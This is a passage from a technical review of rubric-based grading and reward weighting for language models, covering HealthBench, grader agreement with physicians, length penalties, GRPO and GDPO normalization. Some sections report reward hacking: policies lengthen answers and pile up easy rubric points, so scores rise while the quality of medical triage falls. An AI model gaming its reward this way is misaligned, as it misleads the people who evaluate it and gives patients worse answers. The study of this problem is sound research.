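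Rankings can also be more accurate than the ratings they are based on. If a grader rates every essay exactly one level lower than humans do, none of its ratings match theirs, but it ranks the essays in the same order.

Averages can make a grader look more consistent than it is. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. When its main grader judged the same responses on unchanged items a second time, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Yet the grader's overall agreement with physicians ranged only from 0.845 to 0.852 across three separate runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging many runs, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with their 25 scores per item, reduces random changes of this kind but doesn't correct mistakes that the grader makes every time.

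### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to the trade outlet HLTH (2025), it has 5,000 simulated conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, and the model must write the best reply to the last message. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each conversation has its own physician-written rubric, and the rubrics contain 48,562 items, or almost ten per conversation.

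Every item carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward desirable content, and negative points penalize errors and dangerous advice. Items also belong to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The score for a conversation is

score = (points of all items the response meets) / (sum of the positive points)

If a rubric has items worth +7, +3 and −8, a response that meets the first and makes the error described in the third scores (7 − 8)/10, or −0.1. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as 0.

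The grader reads the conversation, the response and one item, then decides whether the response meets that item. The official grading prompt, which Hisada and colleagues translated into Japanese, also gives the grader the item's points, so even here judgments aren't completely separate from weights.

### Testing the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the same verdicts. They cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one item, and usually two physicians judged each case.

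Simple accuracy would be misleading, because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time and a grader that always did so would be right 77% of the time. OpenAI used macro-F1 instead. For each of the two answers, "met" and "not met", the formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the grader gave that answer correctly, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. The grader that always answers "met" scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709.

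Physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1's agreement with them fell in the same range. But the test covers only 34 items, which apply to many conversations, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of items that ask for a particular dose or diagnosis. Matching physicians is also a modest achievement when they split on 22.5% of the cases. Some later tests avoid those cases. For example, *RecurSE* (2026), a study of how graders can improve themselves, compares graders with the majority of physicians and excludes ties.

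 With two physicians per case, that removes every case on which they disagree.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement between physicians. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and 81.8% was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of it.

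Hisada and colleagues tested graders on the narrower, conversation-specific items. Two physicians judged one response per conversation, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The nine graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled answers, on a measure that also gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The two physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but this lower score doesn't show that the graders were more accurate than the physicians. Two people who each matched the settled answers 86% of the time, and made independent mistakes, would agree with each other about 76% of the time.

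*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians judged 159 responses, and the researchers compared each physician with the shared judgment of the other two, asking a fourth when those two disagreed. However, the standard for the grader was lenient. It could pass if the uncertainty range of its macro-F1 included the physicians' average, which is easier with a small sample because a small sample widens that range.

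### Longer answers meet more items

Even when every verdict is correct, the total score can be misleading. A longer answer has more chances to meet items that reward content, but most readers don't want every possible warning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers became two-thirds longer during training on HealthBench.

OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for response length. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a response of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100. Shorter responses gain points at the same rate. OpenAI estimated the penalty by running several of its models at different verbosity settings.

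| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

Before the adjustment, the models rank in exactly the order of their length. Afterwards, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last.

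HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor for clinicians' own questions, has a smaller penalty of 1.47 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe it in *MDIA* as 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. Their medical agent scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent runs on Gemini models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have given higher scores to a style like its own.

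Other developers have adopted the length penalty. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset, it subtracts 3.92 points per 500 characters. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores on this subset of 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39. The penalty turns a small lead for KMed-31B into a 16-point deficit. It works like an extra rubric item that no physician wrote, with a large negative weight, and it lowers the score as much for a necessary warning as for padding of the same length.

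### Checklists compared with overall ratings

Some studies find that narrow questions help. Cook and colleagues (2024) proposed TICK, in which a language model writes a checklist for each task and uses it to evaluate responses. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, report that this work showed that generated checklists bring graders' judgments closer to those of humans. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a similar result for CheckEval, which splits four broad qualities of a summary into 15 yes-or-no items.

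*RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models write, tested whether a grader could pick the response that people had rated higher. Removing the rubric made the grader less accurate, but removing the reference answer reduced its accuracy more. Gunjal and colleagues' training experiments also showed that much of a rubric's apparent benefit comes from a reference answer.

Furuhashi and colleagues' results are mixed. They tested eight graders and six ways of generating checklists, including TICK's prompt without its examples. Each grader judged every response or pair ten times. The researchers compared using no checklist, always using one, and using one only when the ten judgments were inconsistent.

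When graders chose between two responses, checklists usually helped. Having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight graders, and using checklists selectively brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of grader and checklist type. When graders rated single responses from 1 to 5, selective use brought no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations. No type of checklist was consistently best. TICK's prompt was the best choice for three graders in the paired task and for none in the rating task.

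Many individual items also seemed to move a small grader's ratings away from people's ratings. The researchers took the checklists that had this effect as a whole and removed one item at a time. For about 40% of the items, removal brought the ratings closer again, though usually only slightly.

The researchers read a sample of those items and considered over 85% usable, and most of the usable ones matched items that people had written for the same tasks. The human ratings were unreliable, with a correlation between annotators of only 0.35 on the easier half of the rating task. A checklist could therefore improve a grader's judgment and still lower its agreement with those ratings.

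The study also let the grader give the final rating after answering the checklist (implicit aggregation). It shows that answering small questions first doesn't reliably improve an overall judgment, but it doesn't test whether a formula would have combined the answers better.

### Benchmarks for single verdicts

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts on whether a response follows an instruction. To build it, the researchers had four language models grade whole checklists and discarded every item on which all four agreed. The models then graded the remaining items one at a time, and those they now agreed on became the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models reviewed the arguments, and the items on which both reached the same verdict became the hard set.

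GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and unmet items, was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. Guessing would give 50%. The other three graders tested on both sets scored 14 to 26 points lower on the hard one. These figures don't describe ordinary items, because the benchmark excludes items that were easy from the start. The labels are also imperfect. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160. On the hard set, o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that had labeled that set.

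*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) covers research reports and the work of coding agents, and human annotators supplied all 2,458 of its labels. In these settings, the grader may have to search a long record to find the evidence for one item.

Rao and Callison-Burch used 5,003 human-labeled verdicts from seven existing datasets. Their results suggest that asking a narrow question isn't enough to make graders accurate if the answer is a rating. When rating a specific quality of students' essays, the three language models matched the average human rating only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time. On responses from HelpSteer2, always giving the same answer would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three models. This may be partly because people follow unwritten conventions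 about what deserves a 3 or a 4.

The graders also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. A majority vote among several graders can therefore seem reliable while correcting very few errors.

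### One item at a time, or all at once

A grader can answer each rubric item in a separate request or all of them in one reply. Pan and colleagues compared the balanced accuracy of the two methods on part of their benchmark, with and without an explanation before each verdict.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with explanation | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| One at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
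| All at once, with explanation | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| All at once, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Separate grading also made the results depend less on the choice of grader. Three graders judged the same responses from a small model. The share of items they marked as met ranged from 55% to 80% when they answered everything at once without explanations, and from 62% to 74% when they answered in separate requests with explanations.

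One likely reason is that when a grader gives several verdicts in a single reply, its earlier verdicts become part of the input for later ones, so a mistaken "no" on one item can make another "no" more likely. Psychologists have documented a similar halo effect in people since 1920, in which a general impression affects the ratings of separate qualities.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the advantage of grading items separately. Pan and colleagues selected items on which grading all at once had produced disagreement, then took many of the labels from models that graded the items separately. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran their graders both ways, and their main conclusions held either way, including the one about shared errors.

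Explanations may not help every grader. Hisada and colleagues' best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.851 without extended reasoning and 0.825 with a medium amount. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for short justifications, since a long chain of reasoning is different from a short justification.

### Vague items, wrong items and "and"

In Pan and colleagues' tests, most graders did worse than usual on loosely defined items, such as those about task completion, general quality and staying in character. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more on items with value-laden wording, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Precise items can also be difficult. GPT-4o was right only 61% of the time when judging whether things appeared in the required order, although code could sometimes check this instead.

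Even small changes in wording affect verdicts. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted items with a plain machine translation, using the same responses. Verdicts changed on 7.3% of unchanged items and 10.7% of items that differed only in how they were translated. Across all reworded items, including those with new medical content, 17.7% changed. The ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, so comparing rankings can miss many changes in individual verdicts.

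Some rubric items were precise but wrong. In a conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. The grader correctly found that none of the 54 responses met that item, but 48 met a version with the Japanese number. The original HealthBench rubrics also had errors. One rubric gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication and took away 10 for the same advice.

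Items that join two requirements cause a different problem. Suppose a rubric has one item worth 6 points, "Tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive", and two other items worth 2 points each. Responses A, B and C all meet both 2-point items. A also says to call an ambulance but doesn't warn against driving, B warns against driving but doesn't mention an ambulance, and C does neither.

| | A | B | C |
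|---|---|---|---|
| Joined item, strict grader | 4/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Joined item, lenient grader | 10/10 | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| Split into items worth 3 and 3 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| Split into items worth 5 and 1 | 9/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |

With the joined item, a strict grader gives A no credit for the ambulance, and a lenient one gives B full credit even though B leaves the ambulance out. Splitting the item removes the ambiguity, but someone then has to decide how to divide the 6 points. If both new items kept all 6, emergency advice would account for 12 of 16 points instead of 6 of 10.

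Joining requirements in one item also makes graders more likely to err on responses that meet all of them. If a grader recognizes each of two requirements 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it credits a response that meets both only 81% of the time.

Splitting a rubric item isn't always right, because some requirements are worth little on their own. An item that asks for the correct drug and the correct dose should probably stay whole. If it were split, a response that named the right drug at ten times the safe dose would earn half the credit.

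## Where do the weights come from, and do they have the effect they state?

Every item in a rubric needs a weight, and anyone who splits an item in two has to decide how many points each half gets. Physicians set the points for HealthBench. The language model that writes a checklist can also rate each item's importance from 0 to 100. Sparrow's designers gave all 23 rules equal weight. OpenAI fitted weights to rankings that followed from its written policy. ArmoRM's developers fitted a gate to preference data, and the gate gives each prompt its own weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists weights derived from the correlations between items and weights that change during training.

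These weights mean different things. A weight assigned by a physician reflects a priority that another physician can dispute. A weight assigned by a model is a guess about other people's priorities. A fitted weight estimates what annotators rewarded, including anything they rewarded by mistake. A weight that changes during training may depend on what the policy still has to learn. For example, once every response contains an apology, it makes sense to shift weight to other criteria, but the new weights no longer show how much anyone cares about apologies.

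### When equal weights are good enough

In the 1979 paper that recounts the Denver case, Dawes asked how much accuracy is lost when the weights aren't fitted to data. He put every predictor on the same scale, weighted them equally, and compared the resulting predictions with those of a regression. The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes, with the regression tested on cases not used to fit it.

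| What was predicted | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of first-year graduate students | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Fitted weights are unreliable when the sample is small. The data on grades covered only 90 students and 10 predictors, so chance patterns could distort the fitted weights, whereas equal weights don't have to be estimated. The psychiatric data covered 861 patients and 11 test scales, and there regression predicted clearly better than equal weights. Even random weights with the correct signs predicted grades well, with a correlation of 0.51. People who predicted the grades from the same information reached correlations of only 0.33 to 0.37.

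Equal weights still need the right signs. They work when more of each quality is better, whatever the other qualities are, and when the person adding them up knows which direction is better. The pitfall item that began "Does not mention the risks" would have the wrong sign, and no positive weight could fix it.

How much the weights matter also depends on how the items are related. Suppose two items have verdicts on the same scale, with correlation ρ. The correlation between a sum with weights w₁ and w₂ and a sum with equal weights is

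r = (w₁ + w₂)(1 + ρ) / √[(2 + 2ρ)(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂)]

With weights of 3 and 1, r is 0.96 if ρ is 0.5, 0.89 if ρ is 0, and 0.76 if ρ is −0.5. If good responses tend to be good at everything, nearly any positive weights give nearly the same ranking. Weights matter most when responses that do better on one quality tend to do worse on another, as when the response with the right diagnosis is also long and lacks a source.

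Dawes's result is therefore only partly reassuring for someone training a policy. After some training, most responses probably meet the easy items, and the remaining differences may well be trade-offs between items. Dawes could also check predictions against outcomes such as grades. If a hospital wants safety to count double, the data contain no outcome that could be used to check whether it should count triple instead.

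### Fitting weights to a grader's answers

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, fitted weights to human choices between responses. A prompted language model rated each response from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as factual accuracy and readability, and the researchers added the response's length as a fourteenth feature. They rescaled every feature to the same mean and spread, then fitted a logistic regression:

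P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w₁(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + … + w₁₄(s₁₄(A) − s₁₄(B))]))

Each bracketed difference is the gap between the two responses on one feature. The researchers did this with two graders, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows some of the weights for a set of human comparisons of helpfulness.

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
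|---|---|---|
| Is helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Gives enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Is factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Is easy to read, not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Takes the context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between graders, "except for a few features". That is generous, because the rank correlation between the two sets across all 14 features is only about 0.27. The people's preferences were the same in both cases, so the differences come from the graders. If a grader can't tell helpful answers from unhelpful ones, the regression gives "helpful" a small weight, however much people care about it. Readability overlaps with being easy to understand, and a regression can give one of two overlapping features too much weight and offset the excess with a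 negative weight on the other. So the negative weight on readability probably doesn't mean that people dislike readable answers.

A developer who replaces the grader would have to refit the weights, and shouldn't read the old ones as a list of human values.

The weights were still useful. For each prompt, the researchers took the highest-scoring of 16 responses and had Claude 2 compare it with a random one from the same 16. With Flan-T5 as the grader, the chosen response won 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5. The helpfulness question alone reached 70.7%, and the top six features reached 75.4%, slightly more than all 14. With standard errors of about 3 points, these three results are too close to separate reliably.

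Having only 14 weights also made the scores more stable. When Go and colleagues fitted the model on two separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, the two versions gave similar scores, even to the responses that one version had rated highly enough to be picked from 256 candidates. Two ordinary reward models diverged much more. As few as 500 comparisons were enough for stable weights. In another test, the researchers treated a separate reward model as the true standard and fitted both kinds of model to comparisons it had labelled. As they chose responses from larger sets of candidates, the average score from the Flan-T5 features tracked the true score, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 on both datasets. The ordinary reward model's correlation was 0.67 on one and 0.06 on the other.

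### Whose preferences?

A single set of fitted weights averages over people who may want different things. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) fitted weights to each person instead. They wrote eight narrow questions about conversations with a technical-support chatbot, on qualities such as conciseness and choice of citations, and a ninth about overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 answered each question separately, and its probabilities for the possible answers went into a small neural network with one part shared by all 24 human judges and another specific to each judge.

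The researchers trained it on 741 ratings of synthetic conversations, then used it to predict satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4 in 223 real conversations.

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Overall rating only, adjusted for each judge | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, shared weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, weights for each judge | 0.42 | 0.35 |

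The error and correlation columns are hard to reconcile. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 0.82, and predictions with a correlation of 0.35 would normally reduce that only to about 0.77. The paper's claim to explain about three-quarters of the variation rests on the error column, so it is safer to rely on the correlations, which are more modest. The version with weights for each judge did best on both measures.

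In another experiment, the network received the judge's own answers to the eight narrow questions as well as the grader's. The correlation rose to 0.72, so inaccurate answers had lowered it far more than imperfect weights had. With weights shared across judges, the correlation was 0.58, and correcting for how each judge used the 1-to-4 scale raised it to 0.65. About half of the benefit of personal weights may therefore come from differences in strictness, and the rest from judges combining the same qualities differently.

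The network also has two hidden layers, so it isn't a weighted sum and nobody can look up how much conciseness counts for a given judge. Hashemi and colleagues had to remove one question at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the question about whether citations were present reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08.

### Equal and assigned weights, tested

Several recent experiments suggest that assigned weights have little effect. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored slightly higher without importance labels, and Yu and colleagues' score fell by only 0.6 points when they weighted hard rules and principles equally. Fan and colleagues tested this more directly on PointRubric, a dataset with known answers for every item and official weights of 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. Fan and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the weights, using the same hinge loss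 as OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

Each figure below is the share of groups in which the score ranked all the responses correctly. The raw score is the logarithm of the ratio of the grader's probability of "yes" to its probability of "no".

| Grader and type of verdict | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, raw score | 75.8% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Mistral-7B, probability | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
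| Mistral-7B, yes or no | 30.7% | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, raw score | 81.6% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, probability | 81.4% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, yes or no | 56.8% | 58.5% | 62.0% |

The researchers used the official weights of 3 and 1 to compute the correct order, which gave those weights an advantage in this test. The official weights still did no better than equal weights with raw scores or probabilities. They helped a little with yes-or-no verdicts, probably by breaking ties, which count as errors in this test. Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings tested, usually by less than 2 points, but learning them requires a labeled dataset.

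Extreme weights can still do harm. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) weighted three terms, for consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer, usefulness, and avoiding malicious content. When they made the weight on either consistency or usefulness four times as large as the other two, training was unstable and final scores were lower. However, both tests behind those scores measure safety, so the model trained with the larger weight on usefulness could have become more useful without the tests showing it.

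Removing a term had a clearer effect. Without the term for malicious content, the defense rate on the WildJailbreak test fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. This fits Dawes's view that choosing what to measure matters more than choosing the weights.

### Why a stated weight is not the effective weight

Fan and colleagues also explain why the official weights may have failed. Suppose a response either meets an item (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). The grader's score for that item can always be written as

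s = a + D·y + e

Here a is the average score of responses that don't meet the item, and D, which Fan and colleagues call the reward gain, is how much higher the average is for responses that do. The remainder, e, is how far this score is from the average for its group. If the item has weight w, meeting it raises the total by w × D on average, so its effective weight is w × D.

Suppose the grader is good at recognizing whether a response cites a source but unsure about safety. It gives an average score of 0.95 to responses that cite a source and 0.05 to those that don't, so the difference, D, is 0.9. For safety, it gives an average of 0.65 to safe responses and 0.35 to unsafe ones, so D is 0.3. With equal weights, citing a source has three times as much influence on the reward as being safe.

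| | Response A: sourced but unsafe | Response B: safe but unsourced |
|---|---|---|
| Source score | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Safety score | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Total with weights 1 and 1 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Total with weights 1 and 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| Total with weights 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A still wins if someone doubles the weight on safety, even though they would expect the change to make B win. Safety counts for more than the source only when its weight is above 3.

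Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. For them, D is the share of successes that the grader credits minus the share of failures it credits. A grader that credits 65% of safe responses and 35% of unsafe ones also has a D of 0.3. With Mistral-7B as the grader, D averaged 0.71 for yes-or-no verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across items.

### Why equalizing the items made rankings worse

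Fan and colleagues tried to correct the scores by subtracting a from each and dividing by D, so that meeting any item adds exactly 1 on average. They used the true answers, which a developer wouldn't normally have, but the rankings from raw scores still got worse. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With Qwen3.6-27B on a second dataset, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%. With yes-or-no verdicts, the share changed by less than 1 percentage point in either direction, but it was much lower to begin with.

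This is because dividing by D also divides the errors. If the scores for source and safety both typically miss their averages by 0.2, equalizing turns these errors into 0.22 for source (0.2/0.9) and 0.67 for safety (0.2/0.3). Safety's small D had limited the damage from the grader's unreliable verdicts on it. After equalizing, safety has a full share of influence, and its errors have three times as much influence as those for source.

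Fan and colleagues make this precise by splitting the difference between two responses' scores. Let A be the response that meets more of the K equally weighted items, and let D̄ be the average gain. Then

R_A − R_B = D̄(n_A − n_B)/K + G + E

where n is the number of items each response meets. The first term favors the better response whenever D̄ is positive. G compares the gains of the items that only A meets with those that only B meets, and E collects the errors. If A happens to meet the items with large gains, G helps, and if B does, G hurts. Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G was positive but only 86.4% when it was negative. Equalizing makes G zero but can make E much larger.

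Instead of equalizing the gains, Fan and colleagues propose limiting how much any one score can contribute. Their method pools the scores of all responses on all items for one prompt and divides them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to the median of their cluster. The two medians become a floor and a ceiling. In this invented example, A meets items 1 and 2 and B meets only item 3:

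| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 4 | −8 | −1 | 1 |
| Response B | −5 | −6 | 12 | 1 | −7 |

The low cluster (−8, −6 and −5) has a median of −6, and the high cluster (3, 4 and 12) has a median of 4. Clipping to these medians raises the −8 to −6 and lowers the 12 to 4. A now wins instead of B, which had been ahead because the grader was extremely confident about one item.

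Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 37.0% to 42.1% for Qwen3.6-27B on the second dataset. Using only the ceiling worked about as well, ordering 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for both limits. The benefit was larger in training, where policies averaged 52.2 on a writing test with clipped scores, 45.8 with raw scores and 48.5 with probabilities, each over three runs. The training result covers only one small policy and one kind of task, though. Clipping also doesn't make the stated weights accurate, because an item with a small gain still counts for less than its weight suggests.

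### Overlapping items

A weight can be misleading even when the grader is perfect. If two items with weight 1 always get the same verdict, the quality they share effectively has a weight of 2. The effect is smaller when the verdicts are only partly correlated. Suppose three items each have a weight of 1 and verdicts on the same scale, and the first two are correlated at 0.8 with each other and uncorrelated with the third. A response that scores 1 point higher on the first item has a total 1.8 points higher on average, because it tends to score higher on the second item too. A response that scores 1 point higher on the third item has a total only 1 point higher on average.

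The Denver ratings and the bicarbonate rubric both had this problem. It is easy to create by accident, since a model asked to write ten items for a medical answer may write three about the same warning. Fitting the weights can prevent double counting, because a regression divides the credit between overlapping items. But the individual weights then become hard to interpret, as the readability weight of −0.120 showed. Merging the duplicates, or grouping them under a single weight, keeps the weights easy to interpret.

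### What GRPO does to the weights

Under GRPO, an item that every sampled response meets has no effect on the update, whatever its weight, because it adds the same amount to each response's reward and to the group's average. An item that no response meets also has no effect.

A large weight on a rare, severe failure has no effect until a sampled response fails that way. The full weight then applies, and the response gets a strongly negative advantage.

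Dividing by the standard deviation cancels an item's weight when the responses to a prompt differ only on that item. Suppose the item is optional, has weight 0.3, and is met by half the responses. The standard deviation is 0.15, and each reward is 0.15 above or below the average, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would also be +1 and −1 if the item were essential and had weight 1. Weights therefore affect how much items count relative to each other within a group, but they don't make a prompt whose responses differ on something essential count for more than a prompt whose responses differ only on style.

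*Decomposer* (2026), which describes a system that turns symbolic music into programs and uses several rewards at once, also warns that high-variance rewards can dominate the advantage whatever the intended weights. A yes-or-no item with weight w that a share p of the responses meet contributes w√(p(1 − p)) to the spread of scores in a group. Suppose 15 of 16 responses meet a safety item with weight 5, and 8 of 16 meet a style item with weight 3. Safety contributes 1.21 to the spread and style contributes 1.5. Failing the safety item still lowers a response's score more than failing the style item, but most of the responses differ only in style.

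### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, change the order of these steps. GDPO first subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately. It then adds the results with their weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards.

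Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards, and one of two responses earns neither. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the other response earns both, so earning both rewards counts for more than earning one. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives slightly smaller numbers than the formula in the first section.

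Another of the paper's examples doesn't work as described. In it, two responses earn only the first of two rewards, and a third response earns only the second. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, while GRPO gives zeros. But with equal weights GDPO also gives zeros, because each response's non-zero advantages on the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added.

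In experiments with two or three rewards, GDPO did better than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO called software tools more accurately and used the right format more often, based on medians over five runs. In mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for staying within a length limit, GDPO's accuracy on a competition test was up to 6.3% higher. With GRPO, the reward for correct answers began to fall after about 400 training steps.

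A rubric with 30 items and a language model as the grader is a harder case. GDPO divides each item's score by its standard deviation, which has the same drawback as equalizing the gains. If all the responses are safe and the grader gives them probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99, the differences are probably noise, yet GDPO would enlarge them to the same size as a real disagreement on another item. It also changes the penalties for failure. In the example with 16 responses, the penalty would be 5/0.242, or about 20.7, for failing the safety item and 3/0.5, or 6, for failing the style item. The ratio is 3.4 instead of the stated 1.7. An item that every response meets still has no effect.

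Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one, and even a much larger weight on the hard goal may not be enough to prevent this. For example, a model can learn to write short answers long before it learns to write correct ones. No normalization solves this problem. Their solution is to give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold, so a short answer gets no reward for its length unless it is also correct. Models trained this way did better on the hard goal than models trained with just a larger weight on it, and changing the reward weights had more of the intended effect.

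## Can a response make up for a serious failure with easy points?

GDPO's threshold stops a policy from earning points for a short but wrong answer. An ordinary weighted sum has no such threshold. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six items scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A response that recommends the right dose but omits the explanation and the warning scores 0.70. Yet the prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate their rubrics defines an essential item as one whose "omission invalidates the response".

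When a rubric adds up weighted items, a response can make up for failing one item by satisfying others, which is called compensation. Giving one critical item more weight than all the others combined prevents this for that item, but two items can't both have such a weight. A developer who adds up the items has chosen to treat every failure as a loss of points, and the weights only set the size of that loss.

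### Why training finds the easy points

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's response meets item i. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is the usual weighted sum with these probabilities in place of the verdicts. Raising pᵢ by 0.1 therefore adds the same amount for any two items of equal weight, even if one is much harder to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, compares a correct triage decision (how urgently the user needs care), which takes clinical reasoning, with a reminder to stay hydrated, which takes one sentence. If the two items have equal weights, meeting either one earns the same reward.

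Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted items. The policy makes the right triage decision half the time and gives none of the six simple tips on the rubric. Adding the tips would raise its expected score by 6/30, or 0.20. Perfecting its triage would raise it by 0.5/30, or about 0.017. Under GRPO, a response that includes more tips than the others gets a positive advantage even if its triage is wrong. The reward therefore favors adding tips over improving triage, though not every training run will necessarily go that way.

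### Higher scores and worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, using the weighted sum of the verdicts as the reward. Training lasted 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt and Doubao-mini as the grader.

A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the policy's HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, which uses each conversation's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 shared items, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. The grader uses these items to judge, for example, whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

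Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B training and tested the model along the way, much of the drop came in the first 50 steps, as appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

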